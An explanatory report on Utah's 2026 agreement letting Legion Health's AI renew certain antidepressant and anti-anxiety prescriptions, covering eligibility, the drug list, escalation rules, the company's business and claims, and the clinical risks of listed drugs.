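# Legion Health's AI renewals of psychiatric prescriptions in Utah

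## What Utah authorized and what has happened since

In March 2026 Utah signed a 12-month agreement that lets an AI system renew certain psychiatric prescriptions. Legion Health, a San Francisco startup with an online psychiatric clinic, runs the system. The agreement covers people in Utah who already take a common drug for depression or anxiety, such as Prozac or Zoloft, are stable on it and opt in. During a trial phase, a clinician checks every request before the renewal goes out. After that, the AI may send renewals to the pharmacy without a clinician approving them first. The service had not yet opened on 2 December 2026, when *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Legion planned to launch it by the end of the year.

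Utah allows Legion Health's AI only to renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), the system cannot diagnose, start a treatment, change a dose or switch a patient to another drug. The rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also require a licensed physician to make any change in how often the patient takes the drug.

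That office (the Office of AI Policy for short) is part of Utah's Department of Commerce, and the legislature created it in 2024. It cannot grant such a permission alone. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign, and for prescribing that is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's health professionals. In the contract they sign with a company, called a regulatory mitigation agreement, the state agrees not to apply specified rules for a limited time so that the company can test an AI service. The Office of AI Policy stresses that signing an agreement does not mean it endorses the product.

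*Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs*, Hart's report for The Verge, describes how a request is supposed to go. The patient opts in, verifies their identity and proves that the prescription exists, for instance with a photo of the pill bottle. The chatbot then asks about symptoms, side effects and how well the drug is working, and asks specifically about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe reactions and pregnancy. If every answer falls within the pilot's low-risk criteria, the renewal can go ahead. Otherwise, the system must pass the request to a human clinician, which is called escalation. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a human. Legion must turn away patients who are not "stable", meaning anyone with a recent change of drug or dose, or a psychiatric hospital stay in the past year.

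### Renewals, refills and the drugs involved

A prescription in the United States usually specifies a drug, a dose, a quantity and a number of refills. A refill is a further supply under the original order, which the pharmacy can dispense without going back to the prescriber. Once the refills run out or the prescription expires, someone with the legal power to prescribe has to authorize more, and that new authorization is a renewal. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's earlier AI pilot, makes the same distinction on its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* page, where it describes the service as being for a patient whose prescription "has run out of refills". Reporters, Legion and the state often write "refill" when they mean a renewal. This makes the task sound more clerical than it is, because a renewal requires someone to decide that the drug is still right for the patient.

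Ordinarily, a physician or another licensed prescriber handles prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to do so, and Utah's pilots exist because officials there waived the requirements.

Human prescribers vary a great deal in how closely they review each renewal. Some want an appointment first, while others approve pharmacy requests between appointments. Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, told Hart that established patients often need no visit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which concerns the Doctronic pilot, describes primary care requests for long-term drugs often landing in a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with limited review of recent tests or changes in the patient's condition. It also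 describes telehealth companies renewing prescriptions for people their clinicians have never treated, usually without the earlier provider's records. A Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without a prescriber's authorization if the patient is currently using the drug and the pharmacy has it on file. The refill may be for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed.

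The office used these comparisons to argue that an AI service need not have a patient's full medical record before it renews a prescription. They show that many existing renewals are based on little information, but not that those renewals are safe, and the memo gives no rate of harm for any of these routes. The memo also concedes much of the objection. A pharmacist or an urgent-care doctor talks with the patient face to face, and a text exchange with an AI does not reproduce that. A patient's history is also most useful to a prescriber in long-term treatment, because the question is whether anything has changed since the last decision. The memo lists mood stability among the things that a single AI interaction may fail to capture.

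In one of the memo's examples, a patient's full record might show that another clinician has since diagnosed bipolar disorder, which a pharmacy's dispensing history would not reliably reveal. This matters for someone taking an antidepressant because antidepressants can set off mania in some people with the condition. The patient may have picked up every supply on time and look like an easy case for renewal.

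The drugs in the Legion pilot are maintenance medications, which people take for months or years to keep a condition under control. Most are antidepressants, which doctors also prescribe for anxiety. The best-known group, the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), includes fluoxetine (Prozac) and sertraline (Zoloft). SSRIs slow the reabsorption of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Venlafaxine and duloxetine also act on norepinephrine, another of these chemicals, while bupropion and mirtazapine work in other ways.

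The AI may renew only drugs on a closed list, called the formulary. The list excludes all controlled substances, which are drugs under special legal limits because people can misuse them. These include benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives used for anxiety, and the stimulants that many people take for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The list also excludes antipsychotics and lithium, which are not generally controlled substances, because patients taking them need closer clinical oversight.

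### Why the state agreed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its answers to the public that it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating, before anyone changes the law permanently. For the Legion agreement, it cites a shortage of mental health providers in most Utah counties that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to care. It expects automated renewals to get people their medication faster and more cheaply, and to free clinicians for patients with more complex needs.

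Only people who already have a prescription can use the AI, so it cannot give a first appointment to someone who has never found a psychiatrist. It could help people who have lost touch with their prescriber or are between providers, a group that the office's memo on Doctronic mentions. Others affected by the shortage would benefit only indirectly, from the time clinicians no longer spend on renewals. If many renewals already get little review, the time saved per request may be small.

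### From signature to planned launch

Utah and Legion signed their agreement in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic. The founders' launch post on the *Legion Health* page of Y Combinator, a startup investor that backs the company, links to New York Post coverage dated 27 March. The agreement may have gone online a few days later, since TechRepublic wrote on 8 April that it had been posted the previous week.

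The program drew wider attention on Friday 3 April, when The Verge published Hart's report and other outlets picked it up. Hart wrote that the program would start sometime in April and cost patients $19 a month, and that Legion had only a waitlist at the time.

Several April headlines suggested that the pilot was further along. Hart's own piece was titled "Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs", and its opening line said Utah was allowing an AI to prescribe "without a doctor". A few days later, Health Tech World published *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds*. An incident monitor at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also logged the pilot on 3 April. Its entry, *Utah Approves AI Chatbot to Renew Psychiatric Medication Prescriptions* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary that describes the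 chatbot as renewing prescriptions "autonomously".

"Now" was wrong, because a patient in Utah could only join a waitlist that week. "Without a doctor" and "autonomously" were at best early, because a clinician has to review each of the first 250 requests before anything reaches the pharmacy.

Most readers would take "prescribing" to mean that a chatbot chooses a drug for somebody, which the agreement forbids, though the word has some basis because a renewal is a new order to a pharmacy. The AI also doesn't hold its own license. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each order carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it either directly or through a protocol that physicians have set for the system.

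Hart's article explained the limits accurately further down, and other outlets put them near the top. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* has the subheading "Renewal, Not New Prescribing". Legion, like the headline writers, also used loose wording. On the Y Combinator page, it describes itself as the first company with regulatory authorization "to let AI prescribe psychiatric medications". The founders' post there has a section on what they "launched", and it too invites readers to join the waitlist.

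No available report describes Legion starting renewals in April or in the months that followed. Doctronic's AI, part of the same Utah program, had been renewing prescriptions since January, according to Constantin. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the state's medical board, presents early data from Doctronic's pilot but none from Legion's. On 6 October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the state had approved three more pilots. The office's public answers now cover a third company renewing prescriptions, August AI, and two pilots that go beyond renewals, in which Nolla Health's AI may diagnose and treat mild acne and Expect Fitness may deliver physical therapy exercises.

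On 2 December, Legion announced $17 million in new funding. Constantin said the company planned to launch the pilot "by the end of the year" but did not explain the gap since April. Two days later, Pennic (2026), in *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform*, described the pilot's scope and checks in the present tense but mentioned neither an opening date nor a patient. The state's own page on the pilot, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, is similarly ambiguous. Its statement that patients "can request a refill in minutes" is easy to mistake for a description of a running service. As of 5 December 2026, there is no public record of any patient receiving a renewal from Legion's AI.

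The delay may use up much of the pilot's first year. Utah law caps an initial test period at 12 months, and Doctronic's case suggests that the period can start before the first renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy dates Doctronic's pilot from October 2025 to October 2026, although renewals began only around the turn of the year. If Legion's term likewise runs from its signature in mid-March, a launch in the last days of December would leave about eleven weeks. In that time, clinicians would have to check 250 requests before the AI could send any renewals on its own. Legion can ask for a 12-month extension, and the office may grant up to two. The office may also end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

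## Legion Health's business and its own claims

Former Princeton roommates Yash Patel, Arthur MacWaters and Daniel Wilson founded Legion Health in 2021 and went through Y Combinator's startup program that summer. Patel, the chief executive, used to work on Medicare and Medicaid payment policy at the Congressional Budget Office. Wilson, who runs the technology, came from Microsoft, and MacWaters, the president, came from the consulting firm McKinsey. Their published biographies mention no clinical training, but Legion Health's *Psychiatric Mental Health Nurse Practitioner (PMHNP)* job ad lists several psychiatrists as advisers, including Madhukar Trivedi, a professor at UT Southwestern in Dallas.

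Before it treated patients, Legion ran a marketplace where digital health companies could hire mental health professionals by the hour, according to Built In's *Legion Health Gets $2M to Expand Access to Mental Health Care*. By October 2024 it was turning itself into a clinic, Pennic (2024) reported in *Legion Health Raises $6.3M to Fuel AI-Powered Digital Psychiatry Practice*.

The clinic sees patients in Texas by video and bills their health insurance. On Y Combinator's site, the founders describe "human psychiatrists" working alongside AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The job ad differs somewhat, describing Legion's providers as psychiatric nurse practitioners supported by psychiatrists. Psychiatric nurse practitioners are nurses whose advanced training allows them to diagnose and prescribe. First appointments last an hour and follow-ups half an hour.

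Constantin reported in December that Legion had treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas. The company reported more than 25,000 visits over two years in a recruitment ad that was online by mid-June, Legion Health's *Chief Medical Officer, Psychiatry*. Together, the figures suggest that the average patient has had only a few visits. Both figures come from the company, and no outside body has published a check of them. They describe care by human clinicians in another state, so they show that Legion can run a clinic but not that its AI can judge whether to renew a prescription.

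In the same ad, about three months after Utah signed the agreement, Legion sought someone to take charge of its medical standards, including its rules for escalation. It called the job a "founding executive role", which suggests the position was new. Many of the duties involve winning the trust of insurers, regulators and referring doctors.

### Investors and revenue

In December, Legion announced a $17 million Series A, a startup's first large investment round after seed funding. Nava Ventures led the round, and Y Combinator and Alumni Ventures took part. Pennic also lists returning investors, including founders of the health companies Function Health, Modern Health and Everlywell. Legion has now raised more than $23 million in total, which is consistent with this round plus the $6.3 million of seed funding in 2024.

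Legion seems to have raised the money well before the announcement. The June ad already had "$20M+ raised" in its title, and by August a Legion vacancy on the job site Clera had "$23M+ raised". The investors committed their money before the Utah pilot had produced any results, so the funding is little indication of whether the service is safe.

Legion's income so far comes from the clinic. One Legion job ad lists annual recurring revenue (the current rate of income, projected over a year) of $4.2 million, and the June ad lists more than $5 million. Insurers pay for the visits, and the founders said in the clinic's earlier launch post on Y Combinator that most patients pay $30 or less out of pocket.

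For the Utah renewals, Legion would instead charge patients a monthly subscription. Hart and PYMNTS both gave the price as $19. ChatAI's *AI-Powered Prescription Refills Roll Out for Mental Health Care* (2026) gave $20, but it also reported that the service was already rolling out in April, so $19 is better supported. Neither Constantin nor Pennic mentioned a price in December, and Legion may have changed it since the spring.

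At $19 a month, a subscriber would pay $228 a year. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary of that pilot by the law firm Dinsmore, so someone who needs a renewal every three months would pay $16 a year. Legion's own clinic could also be cheaper than the subscription for an insured patient. If the $30 is a price per visit, four visits a year would cost at most $120. The subscription makes more sense for people without insurance, who would otherwise pay full price for an appointment, or for people who can't get an appointment in time.

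### What a subscription rewards

A subscriber pays the same each month whether or not a renewal is due. Legion therefore earns money for as long as the person stays enrolled, which will usually be as long as they take the drug, because someone who comes off an antidepressant has no reason to keep paying.

A clinic that bills insurance also loses income when a patient stops treatment, so the subscription did not create the incentive to keep patients in treatment. But a clinician who sees a patient can suggest a lower dose or a plan for stopping, while Legion's AI can only renew the prescription at the same dose or pass the request to a human. It renews the prescription unless the patient's answers trigger an escalation.

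The flat fee also gives Legion a financial reason to limit escalation, though the agreement requires it to escalate at any sign of danger. Every request sent to a clinician takes paid working time, and a few minutes of a psychiatrist's time could cost more than the $19 monthly fee. Customers who pay for quick renewals may also cancel if the system often turns them away.

Legion also has strong reasons to be careful. Utah can end the agreement at any time, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says patients harmed by the service keep their legal remedies under the agreement. A serious injury during the pilot would also weaken Legion's case for permission elsewhere. The pilot has no patients yet, so nobody can say which of these pressures will matter more.

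The pilot cannot earn much. Clinicians must review 1,250 requests in its first two stages. If each request came from a different person who subscribed for a full year, those subscribers would pay $285,000 in total. Legion would need about 22,000 subscribers to match the $5 million a year that its clinic brings in.

Legion is interested in renewals mostly because of what could follow them. Hart reported that Patel has called the pilot "the beginning of something much bigger than refills". On Y Combinator's site, Legion says the Utah authorization lets it cut the cost of clinical labor as well as administration, moving the industry's economics "from humans to tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI suppliers count to measure and charge for the use of their models. Utah has the more modest aim of freeing clinicians for harder cases.

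Blossom Health, a close competitor, has raised similar sums without asking for this kind of authority. It announced $20 million in funding in March 2026 and said that hundreds of clinicians used its tools to treat more than 10,000 patients (Lazarus, 2026, *Blossom Health raises $20 million to bring an AI ‘copilot’ to psychiatry*). Blossom's founder said its clinical tools help psychiatrists decide, while its AI agents handle billing, scheduling and dealings with insurers, which is much the same idea that Legion's clinic started from.

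### From office work to "autonomous care"

Legion Health published an early recruitment ad, *Founding Engineer*, when it had a little over $1 million in yearly revenue. In the ad, Wilson criticized startups that were trying to automate diagnosis and even replace clinicians. He said Legion would fix operations, such as scheduling, billing and paperwork, and argued that diagnosis wasn't holding mental health care back.

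When Legion Health had revenue above $3.3 million, a newer version of its *Founding Engineer* ad described AI that would also help during visits with treatment plans and decisions about medication. By June the company was describing its goal as "the AI doctor".

In their launch post about Utah, the founders set out a plan in three phases:

1. An "AI-native" clinic, in which humans treat patients and AI does most of the administration.
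2. "Semi-autonomous care", in which AI handles narrow tasks by default and clinicians deal with the exceptions. The founders place the Utah renewals here.
3. "Fully autonomous care" in some well-defined areas, with audits and compulsory escalation.

These are the company's own phases, separate from the stages of review in the Utah agreement. Success in one phase would not show that the next is safe. A phone call can fix a mistake by scheduling software, but an AI that misses the start of a manic episode could keep a patient on a drug that is making things worse. Even a good record on same-dose renewals would reveal little about how well the AI could diagnose patients or choose drugs, because those tasks require judgments the pilot forbids it to make.

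The founders argue that running a clinic first gave them records, prescriptions and messages in one system, which a simple chatbot company would lack. This is an advantage with existing patients, but it may not help much in Utah, where the service is open to people whose prescriptions came from someone else and who will have no history at Legion's clinic. The launch post mentions a safety review based on "medication and chart context", but it does not explain where a new Utah customer's chart would come from.

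### The 95% figure

Legion says its platform "currently automates 95% of the administrative work" needed to treat its patients, and the founders' post gives the figure as 95% or more. The company does not say whether the figure refers to the number of tasks, the hours of work or the cost, each of which would give a different percentage. It also has not published the starting point it measured from.

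The closest thing to evidence for the 95% figure is a staffing ratio. According to a version of Legion Health's *Founding Engineer* ad from when revenue had passed $3 million, its AI agents support more than 2,000 patients with one human support lead. The founders also point to a video demonstration. One support worker for 2,000 patients would be a small staff for a clinic that handles insurance claims, so the company has probably automated a good deal. But the ratio cannot establish the 95% figure, because it leaves out any administrative work that clinicians, contractors or other employees do. Legion was also recruiting an insurance billing lead in the summer of 2026, so at least some administrative work still needed a person.

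The figure measures how much office work the software takes over. Even if accurate, it would have little bearing on the Utah pilot, which depends on how well the AI recognizes patients who should not get a renewal.

### "Fully AI-powered", "first ever" and "nationwide"

The title of the founders' launch post uses the phrase "fully AI-powered psychiatric medication prescriptions", but the text describes the service as semi-autonomous with clinician supervision. The text is closer to the agreement, under which clinicians review the first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. "Fully AI-powered" could at most describe a later renewal that the AI approves and nobody samples for review.

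The founders also wrote that AI at Legion could now do clinical work "in production", a software term for live use with real customers. More than eight months after the signing, Legion was still planning the launch, and its wording had become milder. In the title of its December press release, which Constantin links to, the company announced a "Utah pilot for AI-assisted psychiatric prescription renewals".

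Legion's claim to be first comes in two versions. The broader one is that no company before it had permission to let AI prescribe psychiatric drugs. That is hard to defend, because Doctronic's agreement came earlier and its drug list included antidepressants, as *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) noted in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the launch post, the founders claim only to be the first mental health company with approval to let AI provide medical care, and they add "to our knowledge". This version may well be true, since Doctronic's pilot covers general medicine, but "approval" is too strong a word for an agreement that Utah does not regard as an endorsement.

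Legion Health advertised the service as "nationwide 2026" on its refill website, and MacWaters said it would be in every state "very very quickly", Hart reported in April. He declined to give Hart a timeline. In an ad for nurse practitioners, Legion linked the Utah authorization to a "national rollout" and said it planned to grow tenfold within a year.

Legion has no practical chance of offering the service nationwide in 2026. The agreement gives it no rights outside Utah. Every other state would have to change or waive its own rules on who may prescribe, and federal law could also be an obstacle. The service had not opened in Utah with less than four weeks of the year left, and neither December report on the funding mentions permission from another state.

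Constantin reported that Legion will use the new money to expand to more states, which it can do with ordinary clinicians. Its job listings on Clera support this, as they include remote positions for psychiatrists in "multiple states", with salaries of up to $500,000. For now, the company's growth outside Texas depends on hiring clinicians, though it hopes to reduce the cost of their labor.

### What Legion has published about the AI

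Most of the public detail about Legion's technology comes from its job ads. Several list OpenAI and Anthropic, which make large language models, among its AI suppliers. Pennic describes the company's platform, Northstar, as proprietary software that Legion built from scratch to handle records, insurance checks, scheduling and pharmacy orders. Both accounts can be true if Legion wrote the software that organizes the work and other companies' models read and write the text.

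These descriptions cover the clinic's systems in general. Legion has not publicly identified the model that will question patients in Utah, or explained how much of the decision depends on that model and how much on fixed rules. A fixed rule could, for example, escalate every patient who reports a pregnancy, regardless of the model's assessment of the rest of the conversation. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether published tests of a particular model apply to Legion's service, or whether changing the model during the pilot would call for new tests.

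The company has published no error rates for the renewal system either. Two especially important ones are how often the AI approves a request that a clinician should have seen, which affects safety, and how often it escalates a request that was fine, which affects cost and waiting time. Legion claims "measurably better care" and industry-leading patient satisfaction in its ads, but the ads include no measurements, and both claims are about the clinic rather than the renewal system.

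Legion could have produced some evidence before opening. Its clinicians have presumably handled many renewals in Texas, and the company could run the AI on those past cases and compare its decisions with the clinicians'. This test would miss some problems, such as patients answering a chatbot differently than they would a person, but it would give a first estimate of both error rates. If Legion has run such a test, it has not published the results.

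Once patients start using the service, the agreement will require Legion to report to the state every month on how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints or harm to patients. In April, PYMNTS wrote that findings from the pilot were due before the end of the year. If the service launched in the last weeks of December, there would be almost nothing to report by then.

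## Which patients and medicines qualify

No patient results are available, so the pilot's limits are the best guide to its risks. Utah's signed agreement with Legion sets out who may use the service, which drugs the AI may renew and when it must hand a request to a clinician. TechRepublic and Hart both reported on the terms in April, and the state publishes shorter summaries.

### Who can use the service

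Patients must be Utah residents and must be in the state when they use the service, according to TechRepublic. States regulate medical care based on where the patient is at the time, and Utah can relax only its own rules. A Utah resident away at college in Idaho therefore could not request a renewal from campus.

The patient also needs an existing prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in one public answer that a "licensed physician" must have ordered the drug, but elsewhere on the same page it says "licensed clinician". The difference matters because nurse practitioners write many psychiatric prescriptions, including at Legion's own clinic. The office probably meant the broader wording, and Hart also uses "clinician".

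The agreement excludes anyone whose drug or dose changed recently, but the published accounts do not define "recently." Antidepressants can take several weeks to work fully, and doctors watch patients most closely in the first months of treatment and after a dose change. A two-week cutoff would admit patients still in that period, while a six-month cutoff would exclude most of them.

A patient can meet the definition of "stable" and still be unwell. Someone who has taken the same dose for three years with only partial relief has had no recent change and perhaps no hospital stay. If their symptoms aren't getting worse, the rule on worsening symptoms wouldn't apply either. The chatbot asks how well the drug is working, but Legion has not published which answers would send the request to a clinician.

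Neither the state's summaries nor the news reports give a minimum age for Legion's patients. For Nolla Health's acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the system blocks or escalates anyone under 18. Legion's agreement may contain a similar rule, but this is unconfirmed.

Patients must also keep seeing a clinician. Hart says they must check in every 10 refills or after six months, whichever comes first. According to the state's public answers, the refill limit applies to each medication separately, and the visit can be in person or by telehealth with a clinician licensed in Utah.

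Nearly everyone will reach the six-month limit before the 10-refill limit, because ten refills of a 30-day supply last ten months. The refill limit would matter only to someone who collects a supply every two weeks or so. A subscriber will therefore need about two appointments a year, as well as paying the monthly fee. The published summaries do not specify who pays for the appointments.

### The drugs on the list

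TechRepublic names 14 products from the agreement, counting the two forms of bupropion separately. The table lists a common brand name for each and the conditions doctors most often prescribe it for.

| Drug (brand name) | Class | Common uses |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine (Prozac) | SSRI | Depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, panic disorder, bulimia |
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | SSRI | Depression, panic disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, social anxiety |
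| Escitalopram (Lexapro) | SSRI | Depression, generalized anxiety |
| Citalopram (Celexa) | SSRI | Depression |
| Paroxetine (Paxil) | SSRI | Depression, several anxiety disorders |
| Venlafaxine XR (Effexor XR) | SNRI | Depression, several anxiety disorders |
| Desvenlafaxine (Pristiq) | SNRI | Depression |
| Duloxetine (Cymbalta) | SNRI | Depression, generalized anxiety, nerve pain |
| Bupropion SR (Wellbutrin SR) | Acts on norepinephrine and dopamine | Depression, stopping smoking |
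| Bupropion XL (Wellbutrin XL) | Acts on norepinephrine and dopamine | Depression, including seasonal depression |
| Trazodone | Antidepressant with a sedating effect | Depression, and very often insomnia |
| Mirtazapine (Remeron) | Antidepressant with a sedating effect | Depression |
| Buspirone (BuSpar) | Anti-anxiety drug, not a sedative | Generalized anxiety |
| Hydroxyzine (Vistaril) | Antihistamine | Anxiety, itching |

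SNRIs (serotonin and norepinephrine reuptake inhibitors) slow the reabsorption of both chemicals. SR, XR and XL mark tablets or capsules that release the drug slowly.

One drug seems to be missing from the table, because Hart counted 15 in the agreement. All five that he names are in the table. TechRepublic introduced its list with the word "including", so it may have left one out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doesn't give an exact number, only that the lists in its renewal pilots run from "roughly 20" drugs to roughly 200. It says each signed agreement contains the full list, so a patient whose drug is not in the table can check there.

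Other lists of antidepressants include medicines that might qualify, but they don't establish whether those medicines do. *Antidepressants ST* (2026), a list from Ventura County's health plan in California, includes another SSRI, fluvoxamine. Amazon One Medical, Amazon's clinic business, renews levomilnacipran, vilazodone and vortioxetine through its online service.

Amazon's list also includes the same five SSRIs as Legion's and all three SNRIs. Legion's choice of drugs is therefore fairly ordinary for remote care. The Utah program is new because software may eventually approve the renewal.

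Of the eligible medicines, hydroxyzine is the least like a maintenance medication. Many people take it only when they feel anxious, and according to its US label, no systematic studies have assessed it for anxiety beyond four months of use. A person who has taken it for years may count as stable under the pilot's rules, but a clinician might want to ask why they still need it.

### What the list leaves out

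The published accounts explain the exclusions only in general terms. Hart mentions drugs that need closer oversight or blood tests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it becomes less willing to test an AI as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to undo. Ordinary medical practice supplies more specific reasons for each exclusion that TechRepublic lists:

- Controlled substances. The chance to misuse or sell these drugs gives some people a motive to tell a chatbot whatever will produce a renewal.
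- Benzodiazepines and hypnotics (sleeping pills). Patients can become dependent on them. Suddenly stopping a benzodiazepine can cause seizures, and taking one with opioids can fatally slow a person's breathing.
- Antipsychotics. They can cause weight gain, diabetes and lasting involuntary movements, so clinicians need to examine patients and order blood tests.
- Lithium. The effective dose is close to a poisonous one. Patients need regular checks of the level in their blood, and of their kidneys and thyroid.
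- Valproate, which treats both epilepsy and bipolar disorder. It can damage the liver and cause serious birth defects.
- Clozapine, an antipsychotic for schizophrenia that other drugs have not helped. It can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. The ban on antipsychotics would cover it anyway.
- Any other drug that needs new laboratory work or an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, before a safe renewal. A chatbot cannot carry out either test.

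The pilot can still renew prescriptions for insomnia despite the ban on hypnotics, because it covers trazodone, which doctors widely prescribe in low doses for sleep. The published rules set eligibility by drug and do not mention the reason for the prescription.

It is also unclear from the summaries whether a patient who takes both sertraline and lithium, which is not on the list, may use the AI to renew only the sertraline. That patient may well have bipolar disorder, in which antidepressants need more care. A photo of the sertraline bottle would not show that the patient also takes lithium, though a medical chart would.

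### From request to pharmacy

Legion must first tell the patient that they are dealing with an AI, and the patient must choose to continue. The service then checks the patient's identity and asks for proof of the prescription.

A photo of a pharmacy label normally shows the patient's name, the drug and dose, the prescriber and the date. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says this check gives the service the original prescriber's details, which it can pass to a pharmacist on request. But the label doesn't show what happened after the pharmacy printed it, such as whether the patient stopped taking the pills, another doctor halved the dose, or the patient spent a week in a psychiatric hospital. The system can learn about these events only from an honest answer or a medical record, and Legion may not have records for patients from outside its clinic.

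Patients then answer questions about symptoms, side effects and warning signs such as suicidal thoughts. ChatAI, a less reliable source, reported that the screening also covers drug interactions, but the state's summaries do not mention them.

Legion has not published the wording of the questions, which could affect how many problems Legion finds. A standard questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which scores nine symptoms of depression, would give a score to compare with the patient's last one. An open question about how the patient has been feeling might get a more revealing answer, but some patients might say only that they feel fine.

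An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy. The pharmacist can still send the case back, and Legion must provide a direct line to a licensed professional for this. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), an article mainly about Doctronic, reported that AI renewals must carry a clear notice to the pharmacist that an automated system produced them.

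That notice could be useful because the pharmacist has records of the other drugs the pharmacy has dispensed to the patient, including any the patient forgot to mention to the chatbot. These records may be incomplete if the patient uses several pharmacies.

### When the AI must hand over

According to TechRepublic, the agreement requires escalation in any of these situations:

- signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm
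- signs of mania, or of its milder form, hypomania
- a change related to pregnancy
- severe side effects
- worsening symptoms
- a mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription

Patients can ask for a human without giving a reason. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds broader grounds for involving a human in all its renewal pilots: conflicting information, a case more complex than the agreed limits allow, or signs of a problem that the medication may be causing.

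The office says the tools cannot continue past one of these triggers, but this stop is useful only if the system recognizes the trigger. Software can easily detect a mismatched name. It is harder to interpret a patient who writes that they are "tired of everything", since they may be describing a long week at work or a wish to die, and the system has to recognize that the remark needs clarifying.

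The office also says it writes agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less", and that companies must treat an escalation as the tool working correctly. The published summaries do not explain how this works under Legion's flat fee.

It is also unclear how quickly a human will respond. On its page about the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises "immediate review by a licensed clinician" for risks such as suicidality. But under the agreement, as TechRepublic describes it, urgent reviews can take up to 24 business hours to reach a provider's queue.

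If "24 business hours" means one full working day, a request from Friday at 4 p.m. must reach the queue by Monday at 4 p.m. If it means 24 hours of office time, at eight hours a day, the deadline is Wednesday afternoon. Either way, the limit applies to when the request reaches the queue, and a clinician may read it later.

This would be far too slow for someone in immediate danger of suicide, who needs a crisis line or emergency care within minutes. The summaries do not describe what the chatbot must offer while the case waits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says, in its answers about the acne and physical therapy pilots, that patients "in any active pilot" can request a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any hour. If this applies to Legion too, it would fill part of the gap, provided the chatbot tells patients about it.

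### What can still go wrong with a listed drug

The drugs on the list are safer to renew remotely than the excluded ones, and most long-term users take them without serious harm. Their labels, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves, still warn of several dangers. The published questions cover some of these dangers well but barely address others.

Twelve of the 14 named products are antidepressants, and all twelve carry the FDA's most prominent kind of warning, for increased suicidal thoughts and behavior in children, teenagers and adults up to age 24. These patients need especially close monitoring early in treatment and when the dose changes. The rule against recent changes should keep many of the people at highest risk out of the pilot, depending on the definition of "recent". The chatbot also asks directly about suicidal thoughts. Even if the agreement excludes minors,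 patients aged 18 to 24 could be eligible.

A patient whose antidepressant is setting off mania may feel wonderful at first and report no side effects, so the system could easily miss the mania if it asks only a general question about problems. More specific questions would work better, such as whether the patient needs much less sleep than usual, has racing thoughts or has been spending recklessly. The agreement lists signs of mania as a trigger, which suggests the system should look for them, but the published accounts do not describe how.

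A separate question covers pregnancy, which is particularly important for paroxetine because its label warns of heart defects in babies exposed early in pregnancy. Stopping an antidepressant can bring back serious depression, so a pregnant patient needs advice from a clinician, not just a refusal.

Risks to the heart are harder to catch. Citalopram can disturb the heart's rhythm at higher doses, so its label sets a maximum of 40 milligrams a day for most adults, but 20 for people over 60 and for anyone taking cimetidine, a heartburn drug sold without a prescription. A patient who turns 61 after years on 40 milligrams would count as stable because neither the drug nor the dose has changed, but renewing that dose would give them twice the recommended maximum. A rule that compares age with dose would catch this every time, perhaps more reliably than a busy clinician. Legion has not said whether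 its system includes such a rule.

The citalopram label also recommends ECG monitoring for some patients, including those with heart failure. The pilot excludes drugs that need an ECG for safe renewal, but citalopram is on the list because most people who take it don't need one. To identify those who do, the AI would need to ask about heart disease, fainting and other medicines, including others on Legion's list. Trazodone and hydroxyzine can also affect the heart's rhythm, and doctors often add trazodone to an SSRI to help a patient sleep. If the AI checks each drug separately, it might approve a combination that needs closer review.

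Bupropion can cause seizures, and the risk rises with the dose. Its label rules it out for people with a seizure disorder, people who have had anorexia or bulimia, and people who abruptly stop drinking or taking benzodiazepines. A patient who quit heavy drinking last week might see no reason to report it as a side effect. The question about severe reactions would reveal a seizure only after it had happened. To prevent one, the chatbot would have to ask about alcohol, eating disorders and any history of seizures or head injury.

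Venlafaxine can raise blood pressure, and its label calls for regular monitoring. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a patient who has it can truthfully report feeling well. Asking for a recent reading would be more useful. David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, made a similar point to Drug Topics about Doctronic, whose AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing a blood pressure drug. The six-monthly visit would help if it included a reading, but a video visit might not include one unless the patient had a monitor at home.

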